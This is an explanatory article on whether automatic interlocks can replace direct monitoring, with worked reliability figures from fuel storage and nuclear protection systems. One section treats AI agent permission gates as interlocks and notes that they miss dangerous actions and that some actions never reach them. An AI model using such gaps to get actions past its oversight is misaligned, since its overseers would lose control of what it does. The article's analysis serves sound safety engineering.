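# Can Automatic Interlocks Replace Direct Monitoring of a Safety-Critical System?

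## What interlocks and monitoring each do

An interlock is a device or program that prevents an action, or forces a safe one, unless set conditions hold. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Railway signals, radiotherapy machines and chemical plants also have interlocks. IEC 61497, an international standard for nuclear power plants, covers electrical interlocks that prevent unsafe conditions or ensure particular safe ones, according to its scope note in the standards.ie catalogue. Monitoring, by contrast, measures some property of the system and reports the result to a person or another machine that can act on it.

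Most hazardous plants use both interlocks and direct monitoring. Relying on interlocks alone is tempting because, unlike a switch, a person watching a screen gets tired or gets called away. People who run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are now tempted to do the same. Whether they should depends on exactly what they expect the interlock to do, and an example helps distinguish the possibilities.

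### A tank with a gauge and a switch

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published after the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, gives a worked example of a fuel tank 20 metres tall. The tank holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills through a pipeline at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so at full flow the fuel rises 2.4 metres an hour. A gauge measures the level continuously, and a screen in the control room displays it. At 19.72 metres an alarm alerts the operators, who have five minutes to stop the delivery. At 19.92 metres a separate high-level switch shuts off the flow automatically. The example allows two minutes for the flow to stop completely, during which another 40 cubic metres can come in, enough to fill the remaining 8 centimetres of the tank.

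The gauge provides direct monitoring. It measures the safety-critical quantity itself, the fuel level, and shows it to someone who can act. The switch is an interlock that works through a trip, an automatic shutdown that starts when a measured value crosses a limit. Interlocks can also work through a permissive, a signal that must be present before an action can begin. The switch's signal would be a permissive if the inlet valve could open only while the switch signalled a level below the limit.

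Engineers call an occasion that requires the protective function a demand. For the switch, a demand occurs when the level reaches 19.92 metres, which hardly ever happens on a well-run site. HSE warns that overfill protection may lie dormant for many years, and this causes much of the difficulty with interlocks. The nuclear industry has a term for one kind of demand that the protection fails to respond to, an "anticipated transient without scram". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines it as an accident that begins with an expected disturbance and in which the reactor's fast-shutdown system fails to function.

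### Where the chain can break

An interlock is a chain of sensor, logic and actuator. On the tank, the sensor is the level switch, the logic is the controller that receives its signal, and the actuators are the valve and pump that control the flow. Every link has to work and respond fast enough.

A sensor can fail without leaving any trace. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, explains how this could happen to the high-level switch on the Buncefield tank. When the tank's floating lid reached the limit, it lifted a hanging weight, which raised a magnet, which operated a small contact that started the shutdown. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever, which set off the same sequence however little fuel the tank held. The lever also had a lower position, because the manufacturer had designed the switch to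 detect low levels as well. On a high-level installation, the lower position only disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, and without it the lever could drop after a successful test and leave the switch disabled.

A working sensor can still be in the wrong place. *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a team that reviewed a tank farm and found the highest alarm at 99% of the tank's height. The team judged this a very serious gap because a tank could overflow before an operator heard the alarm and stopped the flow. The trip in HSE's example can be even higher, at 99.6%, because a fast automatic shutdown needs only two minutes, while a person needs much longer to hear an alarm and work out what to do.

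An interlock's controllers can fail in ways that their own diagnostics miss. *Design Lessons from Using Programmable Controllers in the MFTF-B Personnel Safety* (Branun, 1983) describes the interlocks that protected people from high voltage and radiation at a fusion experiment at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Programmable controllers, which are industrial computers, sent the hazardous equipment "permissives", signals that allowed it to operate. The controllers' built-in diagnostics could not detect faults on the outer side of the input and output modules, where the external wiring connects. The output devices there were notorious for failing "shorted", or stuck on, which could leave a permissive on when the controller had not given it.

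An actuator can work as designed and still act too late. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2008) reported that a small feed tank overflowed even though its high-level switch had tripped and its valve had closed. The valve and pump were too far away, and the liquid already in the pipe beyond the valve was enough to overfill the tank. A valve that closes too quickly can also send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline, so HSE notes that some valves must close gradually, and the tank then needs more headroom.

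Designers try to make systems "fail-safe", meaning that the faults they expect lead to the safe state. A valve that a spring closes when the power goes out is fail-safe against a power cut, because the delivery stops and nothing spills. The more worrying fault is a dangerous undetected failure, such as the fallen lever, which would stop the interlock from acting and stays hidden until a test or a demand. A system is therefore fail-safe only against faults that somebody anticipated. HSE's guidance assumes that high-level switches will develop other faults too, and it requires proof tests, which are periodic checks meant to reveal hidden faults.

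Monitoring also depends on a chain, which is slower than an interlock's. HSE's model of an alarm has four links: the sensor, the annunciator that sounds or lights up, the operator, and the final element, such as a valve. The operator has to observe, diagnose, plan and act. In another of HSE's worked examples, the owner of a tank with no automatic trip timed the staff in emergency exercises and then allowed ten minutes for them to respond.

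Gauges can also fail. At 03:05 on the night of the Buncefield explosion, the gauge display stopped changing while petrol kept flowing into the tank. The gauge's three alarms used the same measurement, so they did not sound. The COMAH Competent Authority found that control room staff routinely relied on alarms to prompt them to act. The tank was overflowing by 05:37.

Still, a failed gauge is easier to notice than a failed high-level switch. A working gauge moves during a delivery, so a flat reading while fuel is coming in is evidence of a fault that anyone who looks can see. Watching the level rise in the correct tank is also one of the operators' tasks on HSE's list. A working high-level switch shows no change for years, so operators can't tell it from a failed one by watching it.

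### Commands and positions

Suppose the switch trips and a lamp on the control panel changes from "open" to "closed". If the lamp takes its signal from the controller's output, it is a command indication, which shows the command sent to the valve. If it takes its signal from a sensor on the valve, it shows the valve's actual position. The distinction is easy to forget because the two almost always agree, but they differ when the valve sticks.

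One remedy is to display both a device's commanded state and its actual state. Tockey (2015) recalled this rule from a plutonium purification system in *HMI and TMI ("Three Mille Island", not "Too Much Information")*, a mailing-list post prompted by the valve displays at the Three Mile Island reactor. Every device had an indicator for each state, mounted side by side so that an operator could spot a disagreement at a glance, provided the sensing instruments were working.

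A machine can do the monitoring. At Livermore, Branun and colleagues wired a dedicated input to every critical output, so the controller's program could compare the state it had ordered with the state it observed. If the two differed for longer than a normal change takes, a relay cut the power to the permissives, and the hazardous equipment went to its least hazardous state. This suggests that the argument over interlocks and monitoring is only partly about machines and people, and that much of it is about what to measure.

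Even a valve's true position is only an indirect measure of the hazard. In the CCPS case, two adjacent lamps would both have correctly shown "closed" while the tank overflowed. One could measure the current at the controller's output, the position of the valve, the flow in the pipe, or the level in the tank. Each of these rules out some failures that the one before it leaves open, but only the level measures the hazard directly.

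HSE advises that an automatic trip should also sound an alarm, to prompt someone to check that the trip has succeeded. In its worked example, the two minutes for a fully automatic shutdown include time for an operator to close a second valve from the control room if the trip has failed.

### Three claims in one question

The question "Can an interlock replace direct monitoring?" mixes three separate claims. Each requires different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

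An interlock can prevent a specified hazard without an observer. A high-level switch on a fuel tank, for example, can close a valve even if nobody in the control room is awake. The evidence for how often it will do so on demand consists of proof tests, failure records and the reliability calculations that engineers base on them. But the switch guards against only one event in one tank. It offers no protection against a leak at the base, and if fuel is going into the wrong tank, the switch there will not act until that tank is nearly full. Operators with a level display can catch a misdirected delivery early. HSE has them confirm that the right tank is receiving the fuel and check that the level in the idle tanks is not rising.

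A second claim is that people may infer that a system is safe because its interlock has not tripped. A working switch that has not tripped shows only that the level is below 19.92 metres. At full flow, the switch is silent both when the tank is at 3 metres, about seven hours from a trip, and when it is at 19.9 metres, half a minute from one. It is also silent if it is broken. Evidence on whether people draw the inference anyway comes from accident investigations and from experiments on people who supervise automatic systems. The staff at Buncefield evidently drew it from the silence of the gauge's alarms.

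If we knew that the switch worked, the absence of a signal from it would at least be informative. The remaining claim, that an interlock's own diagnostics can establish that it works, is therefore important. Branun's paper has evidence for and against this claim. The self-tests that the Livermore engineers added caught two dangerous faults that the controllers' standard diagnostics could not detect. In one, an output transistor kept passing a few milliamps after a deliberate short circuit, and only the supervising input registered the leak. In the other, a faulty chip made one input module respond in place of its neighbours. A routine exposed this fault by briefly cutting the current to all inputs and checking for any that still read "on". Branun thought that the fault, if undetected, could have kept an important interlock from opening.

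During the first checks of the installed system, the relays that engineers had attached to several permissives stayed energised when the backup relay should have cut them off. No component had failed. Current was flowing back through the modules' indicator lights and the supervising inputs, so the hardware added to check the permissives was helping to keep them energised. The engineers discovered this by connecting real loads to the outputs and observing the result. One laboratory's experience cannot establish how common such problems are. That would require records of faults that diagnostics missed, separate channels that failed together, and interlocks that passed their tests but did not act when needed.

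### The same parts in software

AI agents can edit files, run scripts and send data over a network. A permission gate is a new kind of interlock for these agents: software that allows, blocks or escalates each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. In the gates described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second AI model takes over approvals that a person used to give. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start with such a gate from 14 August, but said that the gate does not eliminate risk.

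The gate's nearest counterpart on the tank is the controller that issues a permissive, since the command cannot proceed without that signal. The gauge has no real counterpart in the gate. The gate evaluates a proposed command, together with some record of the session. People care about the condition of the files, servers and accounts after the command has run, but that condition does not exist yet when the gate evaluates the command, so somebody has to measure it separately. The gate fails on demand when it lets a dangerous action through, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Some actions never reach the gate. OpenAI's reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a set boundary, much as a shutoff valve on one pipe does nothing about a second inlet. In its documentation, OpenAI advises using the reviewer alongside monitoring, not as a replacement for it.

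## What theory shows about hidden failures and unmeasured states

Operators cannot tell a working high-level switch from a failed one by watching it, so engineers calculate the interlock's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not act when needed. The PFD depends on how often dangerous faults occur and how long each one stays hidden. A plant's owner usually has more control over how long faults stay hidden than over how often they occur.

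### The average between two tests

Take a single channel: one sensor, one controller and one valve, with no backup. Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, that a perfect proof test every T hours finds any fault, and that technicians repair it at once. Just after a test, the channel works. The chance that it has failed by t hours later is

1 − e^(−λt)

which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. A demand can come at any moment between two tests, so the PFD is the average of this chance over the whole interval:

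PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

The factor of one half appears because the chance of a fault rises almost linearly from zero to λT, so its average is about λT/2.

One example in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 57 years, and a yearly test, so T = 8,760 hours. Then λT is 0.0175 and the PFD is 0.0088, which means the channel would fail on about one demand in 114.

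The PFD is also the average share of time the channel is dead, here about 77 hours a year, but that time is concentrated in rare, long outages. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that such a component would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. When a technician finds it dead, it will have been dead for about six months on average. A site with 25 such components can expect to find a dead one roughly every two years.

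The chance of a dead channel is near zero after a test and rises to 0.0174 just before the next one, so the average understates the risk late in the interval. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, points out that a channel can meet a target on average but miss it for part of every interval.

SINTEF complains that manufacturers often predict a failure rate that is a tenth or less of the rate seen in operation, partly because they leave out failures they blame on the user, such as a sensor left in override after maintenance. The fallen lever on the Buncefield switch would belong in that group. Since the PFD is proportional to the failure rate λ, a tenfold error in λ produces a tenfold error in the PFD.

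### Faults that the test misses

Few real tests find every fault. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) calls the assumption of a perfect test "overly optimistic" for many applications, because provoking a real upset in a chemical process can be impractical or dangerous. Technicians therefore test under conditions that differ slightly from those of an emergency. SINTEF gives the example of a gas detector with a special port for test gas, which can pass its test while dirt blocks the ports that real gas would enter. A valve may also close smoothly in a routine test but lack the force to close against the pressure it would face in an emergency.

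Suppose that the yearly test finds 90% of dangerous faults, its "proof-test coverage", and that the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. Each group of faults follows the same formula with its own interval, so the two terms add up, as they do in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*:

PFD ≈ ½ × 0.9 × λ × (1 year) + ½ × 0.1 × λ × (10 years) = 0.0079 + 0.0088 ≈ 0.017

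The test misses one fault in ten, but these faults contribute more than half of the PFD because each lasts ten times as long. More frequent testing hardly helps. Running the same test every month would lower the PFD only to 0.0094, which is worse than a perfect test once a year. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the same limit for a shutdown valve on a plant that stops only every four years. Partly closing the valve every three months cuts its PFD from 0.032 to 0.015, but even doing this hourly could not bring it below 0.014.

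Gabriel and colleagues give 15 to 20 years as the usual time before a full overhaul or replacement, so the ten years used in the example is not pessimistic. In the worst case, the hidden faults last as long as the plant. At 20 years, the PFD in the example would be 0.025.

Some faults will never show up in a scheduled test. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) sorts dangerous failures into those that online diagnostics detect, those that only a proof test detects, and those that only a real demand reveals. SINTEF adds a separate term to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for this last group, which includes programming errors in cases that the test never exercises.

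### Faults that the channel finds itself

Self-diagnosis attacks the hiding time directly. Many controllers and sensors run automatic checks, such as looking for a lost signal or a reading outside the possible range, and the share of dangerous faults that these checks find is the "diagnostic coverage". Let λ now stand for the rate of all dangerous faults, with the same value as before. Suppose that self-diagnosis finds 90% of them, that technicians repair each of these within 8 hours while the plant keeps running, and that a perfect yearly test finds the rest. Then

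PFD ≈ 0.1 × λT/2 + 0.9 × λ × (8 hours) = 0.00088 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0009

This is a tenfold improvement on the channel without self-diagnosis. The repair term has no factor of one half because the channel is unavailable for the whole repair, but 8 hours is so short that the term adds little to the total.

The gain depends on how quickly the fault is repaired, though, and usually on a person responding to it. SINTEF stresses that the value of detecting a fault depends on whether it shuts the plant down or only raises an alarm that an operator has to answer. If repairs took 30 days, the PFD would be 0.0022, and if everyone ignored the alarm until the yearly test, it would return to 0.0088. The best of these figures therefore depends on someone monitoring the interlock's health instead of the level in the tank.

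An imperfect test also raises the PFD. If the yearly test finds only 90% of the faults that self-diagnosis misses, and the rest go undetected for ten years, the PFD almost doubles, to 0.0017. The same faults may well escape both checks. For example, a stuck float would escape both a self-test of the electronics and a proof test that injects a false signal into them.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face no more than one demand a year, each level covers a range of average probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 runs from 0.01 up to 0.1, SIL 2 from 0.001 up to 0.01, SIL 3 from 0.0001 up to 0.001, and SIL 4 from 0.00001 up to 0.0001. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process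 Modelling*, SIL 4 has a lower limit because the standard does not allow claims of better than one failure in 100,000 demands.

| The single channel | Average PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect yearly test | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| Yearly test finds 90% of faults, the rest stay hidden for ten years | 0.017 | SIL 1 |
| Self-diagnosis finds 90% of faults, perfect yearly test finds the rest | 0.0009 | SIL 3 |

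The hardware has the same rate of dangerous faults in every row. The results span three levels only because of different assumptions about who finds the faults and when. Both of the better results are also close to the edge of their band. The channel with the perfect yearly test is above 0.01, outside SIL 2, for about the last five months of each year, and the self-diagnosing channel would leave SIL 3 if repairs took longer than about three days.

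To earn a SIL, a function must meet other requirements besides having a PFD in the right band. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) sets out the minimum hardware requirements of IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard. At SIL 3, a function must survive any single hardware fault. The self-diagnosing channel would not qualify, however good its PFD, because it is a single channel. It would need a second channel, which helps only to the extent that the two do not fail together. The λT/2 formula does not cover errors built into a design, which are the concern of "systematic capability". The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the next in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's summary of changes (2026) lists a clearer separation between systematic capability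 and the SIL that a function requires.

### When the formula fails

The accident rate remaining with an interlock is the demand rate D times the PFD. With 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 0.0088, that is about one accident in 1,100 years. With 100 demands a year, the same calculation gives 0.88 accidents a year, which is far too high if people repair the channel after each accident. The channel develops only 0.0175 dangerous faults a year, and each fault could then cause at most one accident.

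The error lies in the assumption that tests find the faults. With frequent demands, a demand nearly always gets there before the next test. One can correct for this by counting faults, and asking how likely it is that a demand arrives between a fault and the next test. If demands arrive at random, the accident rate is roughly

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

When DT is small, the bracket is about DT/2, and the result is the familiar D × λT/2. When DT is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches λ, or 0.0175 a year, so yearly testing has almost no effect. HSE's rule of thumb is therefore that D × T should be far below 1.

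For functions with more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 uses a different measure, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For a single channel, this is λ. At 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, the channel that reached SIL 2 under rare demands reaches only SIL 1 under frequent ones, with the same hardware. The boundary at one demand a year is a convention, which Hokstad finds somewhat arbitrary in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* replaces it with a single expression for low, medium and high demand rates.

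Some engineers still use the PFD when demands are moderately frequent, and compensate by testing more often. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate how much testing this would require for a gas flare system with a mechanical backup and an accident target of one in 10,000 years. At 20 demands a year, technicians would have to test the interlock every ten days, or daily if the target were ten times stricter. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic and expect that so much testing would wear out the equipment. They would rather give credit for the demands that the interlock has handled.

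*Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) counts a demand as a test only if a thorough inspection follows, because a successful response can leave failures hidden. The paper gives the example of the blowout preventer on an oil well, whose clamps hold up the drill pipe in ordinary work and seal the well in an emergency. Holding the pipe shows that the clamps close, but not that they seal. Likewise, if any two of three gas detectors can raise the alarm, a correct alarm does not show whether the third one works.

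The formula fails more completely for software. A worn valve stays failed until somebody repairs it, so we can measure the share of time it is out of service. A program with a logical error keeps running and gives the wrong answer whenever a certain input comes up. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* shows that the PFD in the standard's sense, an average of downtime, can be zero for such a program even though its chance of failing on a given demand is not. The miss rate of a permission gate for AI agents is also a chance of failure per demand, so it cannot be calculated with λT/2.

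### What a quiet record proves

Owners of an old interlock often point to its years of service without an incident. The likelihood ratio measures how far this history should shift anyone's opinion. It is the probability of the history if the interlock works, divided by its probability if the interlock has failed.

Suppose demands arrive at random at an average rate of 0.1 a year, and assume for now that every unprotected demand causes an accident that people notice. A demand then produces a trip if the interlock works and an accident if it has failed. A year with neither is a year without a demand, which has probability e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, whether or not the interlock works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a quiet year provides no evidence about the interlock's condition.

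If nobody tests the channel from the earlier example for ten years, the chance that it is dead rises to 16% as the hardware ages. A record of no trips or accidents over those ten years does not lower that figure.

The problem is worse if the harm can go unseen, as when fuel seeps into the ground at an unstaffed site. A dead interlock is then certain to produce a silent year, while a working one does so with probability 0.905, since it would trip on any demand. A silent year is therefore slight evidence that the interlock is dead. Over ten years the probabilities are 1 and 0.37, so someone who began with even odds should be 73% sure that the interlock is dead. In most real cases, people notice some of the accidents. If they notice a fraction v, the likelihood ratio in favour of a dead interlock after t silent years is e^(0.1 × t × (1 − v)). This is never below 1, so in this model no length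 of silence is evidence that the interlock works.

A test helps distinguish a working interlock from a dead one by creating a demand to which they respond differently. If a test detects 90% of faults and a working channel always passes, a pass is ten times as likely from a working channel as from a dead one. A correct trip on a real demand is stronger evidence, since a dead channel could not have produced it.

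For this reason, assessors of safety software count demands rather than years. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the usual requirement, which is that the software handle a fixed number of random demands without a failure. For 95% confidence that the chance of failure per demand is below 1 in 100, that number is 299. At 0.1 demands a year, 299 demands would take about 3,000 years, so the demands have to be artificial.

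Artificial demands may resemble one another too closely. A long run of passes could mean that the software has no faults, or that the tests are so alike that software which passes one will pass them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out the consequences for a cautious assessor who allows for both possibilities. If the assessor starts out 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system is free of faults, further passes never reduce confidence in its reliability. Without some initial confidence that the system is fault-free, a very long run of passes can reduce confidence in its reliability, because it suggests that the tests are repetitive, as the lever test at Buncefield was.

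### Different states, one answer

The interlocks discussed so far may have failed, but even one that works perfectly leaves people without some information about the system, and control theory describes exactly what is missing. The "state" of a system is the list of quantities that determine what it will do next, such as the level, temperature and inflow of a tank. A system is "observable" if one can reconstruct its whole state from measurements over a period of time.

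A yes-or-no permission depends on few variables and has only two values, so many different states produce the same value. In the 20-metre fuel tank with its trip at 19.92 metres, the switch permits filling both at 20% full (4 metres) and at 94% full (18.8 metres). At full flow, the tank is more than six and a half hours from a trip at the lower level and 28 minutes from one at the higher. Someone deciding whether to accept another delivery needs to know which level the tank is at, but the permission is the same for both. More switches would reduce the ambiguity, but ten of them at different heights would divide the level into eleven bands and so amount to a crude gauge.

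One objection to this argument is that observability concerns measurements over time, and a history of switch readings contains more information than a single reading. Suppose that fuel has been coming in at full flow for two hours and the switch has not tripped. The level has risen 4.8 metres and is still below 19.92 metres, so it must have started below 15.12 metres, which rules out the tank that was 94% full. But this deduction requires knowing the inflow and knowing that the switch works, and the switch cannot provide either. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) notes that unmeasured inputs and faults both make it harder to estimate a state. If a misdirected delivery is entering the tank, or the switch has failed, the deduction about the starting level is no longer valid.

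### Whether one variable is enough

A defender of interlocks can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs the whole state. Preventing an overflow, for example, requires knowing the fuel's level but not its temperature. Control theorists have formalized this idea as "functional observability". A system is functionally observable if a chosen function of its state can be reconstructed from the measurements, even if the rest of the state remains unknown. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for linear systems, and *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) extends the idea to nonlinear ones. *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2023) notes that in many applications part of the state can be stably estimated even though the full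 state cannot, and lists fault detection among the uses of such partial estimates.

The reply is correct, and a trip needs even less than the level, since it only has to establish whether the level has reached the limit. But the reply holds only if the measurements determine the function on which the hazard depends, and that is easy to get wrong. A pressure sensor at the bottom of a tank measures the weight of liquid above it. This determines the load on the floor even if nobody knows the level or the density, but it doesn't determine the level, because 18 metres of one liquid gives the same reading as 19.8 metres of another that is about 9% less dense. An overflow trip that used this sensor would be safe only for the liquid it was set for.

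Measuring only the level may not be enough. The trip leaves just enough room for the 40 cubic metres that arrive while the flow stops. If the pipeline delivered 1,500 cubic metres an hour instead of 1,200, 50 cubic metres would arrive and the tank would overflow, even with every part of the interlock working as designed. Because whether the trip comes in time depends on both the level and the inflow, an interlock that measures only the level is sufficient only while something else keeps the inflow within its limit, and someone has to check that it does.

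The two halves of the theory are connected because the condition of the switch is part of the system's state. A dangerous undetected failure is a variable that affects what the system will do but that ordinary measurements do not reveal. Below 19.92 metres, which is most of the tank's range, even an accurate gauge does not reveal a failed switch, because a working switch and a failed one both permit filling. The gauge reveals the failure only once the level has passed that limit, and at full flow two minutes of filling then remain, which is no more than the shutdown needs. A proof test can reveal the failure while the tank is nearly empty. With the gauge, an operator can still stop the delivery at the 19.72-metre alarm without knowing whether the switch works.

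## Failure records: how often redundant safety channels fail together

The usual remedy for an unreliable safety channel is to add a second one. Suppose the 20-metre fuel tank has two high-level switches, each with its own controller and valve, and either can stop the delivery. The tank then overflows only if it is overfilled while both channels are out of action. This is very unlikely if the channels fail independently, but much more likely if a single cause can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

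### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is to split each channel's dangerous failure rate λ in two. A share β of the failures comes from causes that hit all the channels at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes one channel at a time. For two channels of which one suffices, with a perfect test of both every T hours,

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

The first term is the chance that the two channels have failed separately. Each channel's chance of having failed rises linearly between tests, so the chance that both have failed rises with the square of the time since the last test. Averaging that square over the test interval gives the factor of one third. The second term applies the single-channel formula to shared faults, because a second channel gives no protection against them.

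With the failure rate and yearly test used earlier for one channel, λT is 0.0175 and the results are:

| β | Separate failures | Shared failures | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0 | 0.00010 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.00019 |
| 0.04 | 0.00009 | 0.00035 | 0.00044 |
| 0.1 | 0.00008 | 0.00088 | 0.00096 |

The single channel had a PFD of 0.0088. Adding a second channel lowers the PFD by a factor of about 86 if β is zero, but only by a factor of nine if β is 0.1, when shared faults account for 91% of the remaining PFD. At that β, a third channel would lower the PFD only from 0.00096 to 0.00088. Shared faults contribute more than independent ones once β is slightly above 1%, so the benefit of redundancy depends heavily on β, which nobody can determine by inspecting the hardware.

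The model is crude, since a real shared cause may disable only two of four channels. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that American nuclear analysts mostly use instead. It assigns a separate "alpha factor" to each number of failed components, so α₂ is the share of failure events that disable exactly two components in a group, α₃ is the share that disable exactly three, and so on.

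### Reactor shutdown systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a series of studies of reactor protection systems, the interlocks that shut a reactor down. In pressurised-water reactors, such as Westinghouse's, breakers supply the power that holds the control rods up, and a trip opens the breakers so that the rods fall into the core. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) covered Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, engineers evaluated about 15,000 events. They sorted the relevant ones by component, type of failure, means of detection and plant status, and separated independent failures from common-cause ones. The laboratory evaluated about 7,000 events for General Electric reactors over the same years. A study of Combustion Engineering reactors from 1984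 to 1998 began with about 2,400 events, which the laboratory classified in the same way.

The automatic system in the main Westinghouse design had an estimated 2.2×10⁻⁵ chance of failing on demand, or about one in 45,000, with a 90% range from 5.8×10⁻⁶ to 5.7×10⁻⁵. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of that chance. The engineers estimated how often each part fails and combined the results in a fault tree, a model of the combinations of faults that would defeat the system. They did not get the figure by counting failed shutdowns.

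One pair of circuit cards accounted for 46% of the total. The system has two parallel halves, or "trains", and each has a single card that passes the trip order to the breakers. In 1989, maintenance work at one plant disabled both cards while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the fault before the plant returned to power. The manufacturer has since changed the design and the plants have changed their procedures, but the cards were still the largest contributor in the study. The breakers contributed 7%. After the breaker troubles of the early 1980s, the best known of which were the failures at Salem in New Jersey, most earlier analyses had predicted that the breakers would dominate.

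The engineers also calculated that letting an operator order the shutdown by hand lowers the failure probability by about 75%, to 5.5 in a million, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the cards. Multiplying the published percentages by the two totals gives the contribution from each type of failure. With or without the operator, the breakers contribute about 1.6 in a million and stuck rods about 1.2 in a million, because the manual order has to work through the same breakers and rods. The contribution from common-cause failures in the measuring channels falls by only about 40%, perhaps because an operator whose channels have failed gets less warning that a shutdown is needed. A person is evidently a good backup for an interlock only where the person's information and controls don't depend on the parts that have failed.

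### Counts of shared failures

The NRC's common-cause database covers many other components. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) count an event only if a single cause makes at least two components in the same system of one plant fail or degrade, close enough together to put the safety function in doubt. An event is "complete" if every component in the group fails fully and at effectively the same time. From 1997 to 2020, the database recorded 405 events, 69 of them complete. Design faults were the most frequent cause overall, but environmental causes, human error and design faults caused similar numbers of complete events.

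For a typical group of two components, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate α₂ at 0.02, half the previous estimate of 0.04. This corresponds to a β of about 0.04. Out of 100 failure events in such pairs, 98 would disable one component and two would disable both. Each component would then fail 49 times alone and twice with its partner, so β is 2/51. At a β of 0.04, the PFD in the table above is 0.00044, over four times the figure for independent channels.

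The average covers a wide range. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 0.01. For the moving screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, α₂ is 0.15 when extreme conditions clog them, because a mass of debris can reach every screen at once. Ma and colleagues now prefer separate starting estimates for each type of component, and those for valves are 20 to 100% higher than the general ones. A pair of shutoff valves on a fuel tank could therefore have a β above 0.04.

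*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run since 1997, with nine countries now contributing. The database holds 2,197 events, including cases in which a shared cause only weakened the components. In 173 events every redundant component failed, and in another 267 at least two failed but not all. Chatri and colleagues attribute most of the complete failures to human actions in design or operation rather than to manufacturing defects.

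The database has a category for level-measuring equipment, the closest match to the tank switch. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* (2025) limits it to instruments in reactor protection or emergency safety systems. Chatri and colleagues list 178 events for this category, ten of them complete failures, in 11,620 "group-years" (one group-year is one set of similar components observed for a year). That is one complete failure in about 1,160 group-years, which would correspond to a β of about 0.05 if these instruments had the failure rate assumed for the tank switch. This is close to the American figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because many of the groups have more than two channels and their true failure rate may differ. Still, both sources suggest that the 0.1 in the example is pessimistic for nuclear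 equipment, and that shared faults would dominate even with a lower value.

### One power supply and two trains

Ma and Kvarfordt's database excludes failures that begin in equipment outside the component's boundary. This seems to leave out the loss of a power supply that feeds several channels, which analysts are supposed to include in the plant's fault tree. Information Notice 97-81, NRC's *Deficiencies in Failure Modes and Effects Analyses for Instrumentation and Control Systems* (1997), describes five cases in which plants had overlooked this kind of problem or a similar one. A failure modes and effects analysis examines how each part can fail and what would follow. Staff found all five faults by considering hypothetical accidents, none of which had occurred.

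Two of the cases, at Crystal River 3 in Florida and Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania, had the same design fault. Three measuring channels monitored the plant, and a signal from any two started the emergency equipment in both trains. One direct-current supply, bus A, powered two of the three channels and the circuits that operators needed to override the signal once the equipment was running. If bus A failed during a loss-of-coolant accident and a loss of outside power, train A would lose functions as expected. Train B would start, but operators could not override its signal and regain control. At Crystal River, certain injection valves would stay open, and operators could not close them remotely even if the leak was in one of the injection pipes. At Three Mile Island, operators could not take manual control of the valves that switch the pumps to a new source of water when the storage tank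 runs low. Both plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could recognise the condition and work around it.

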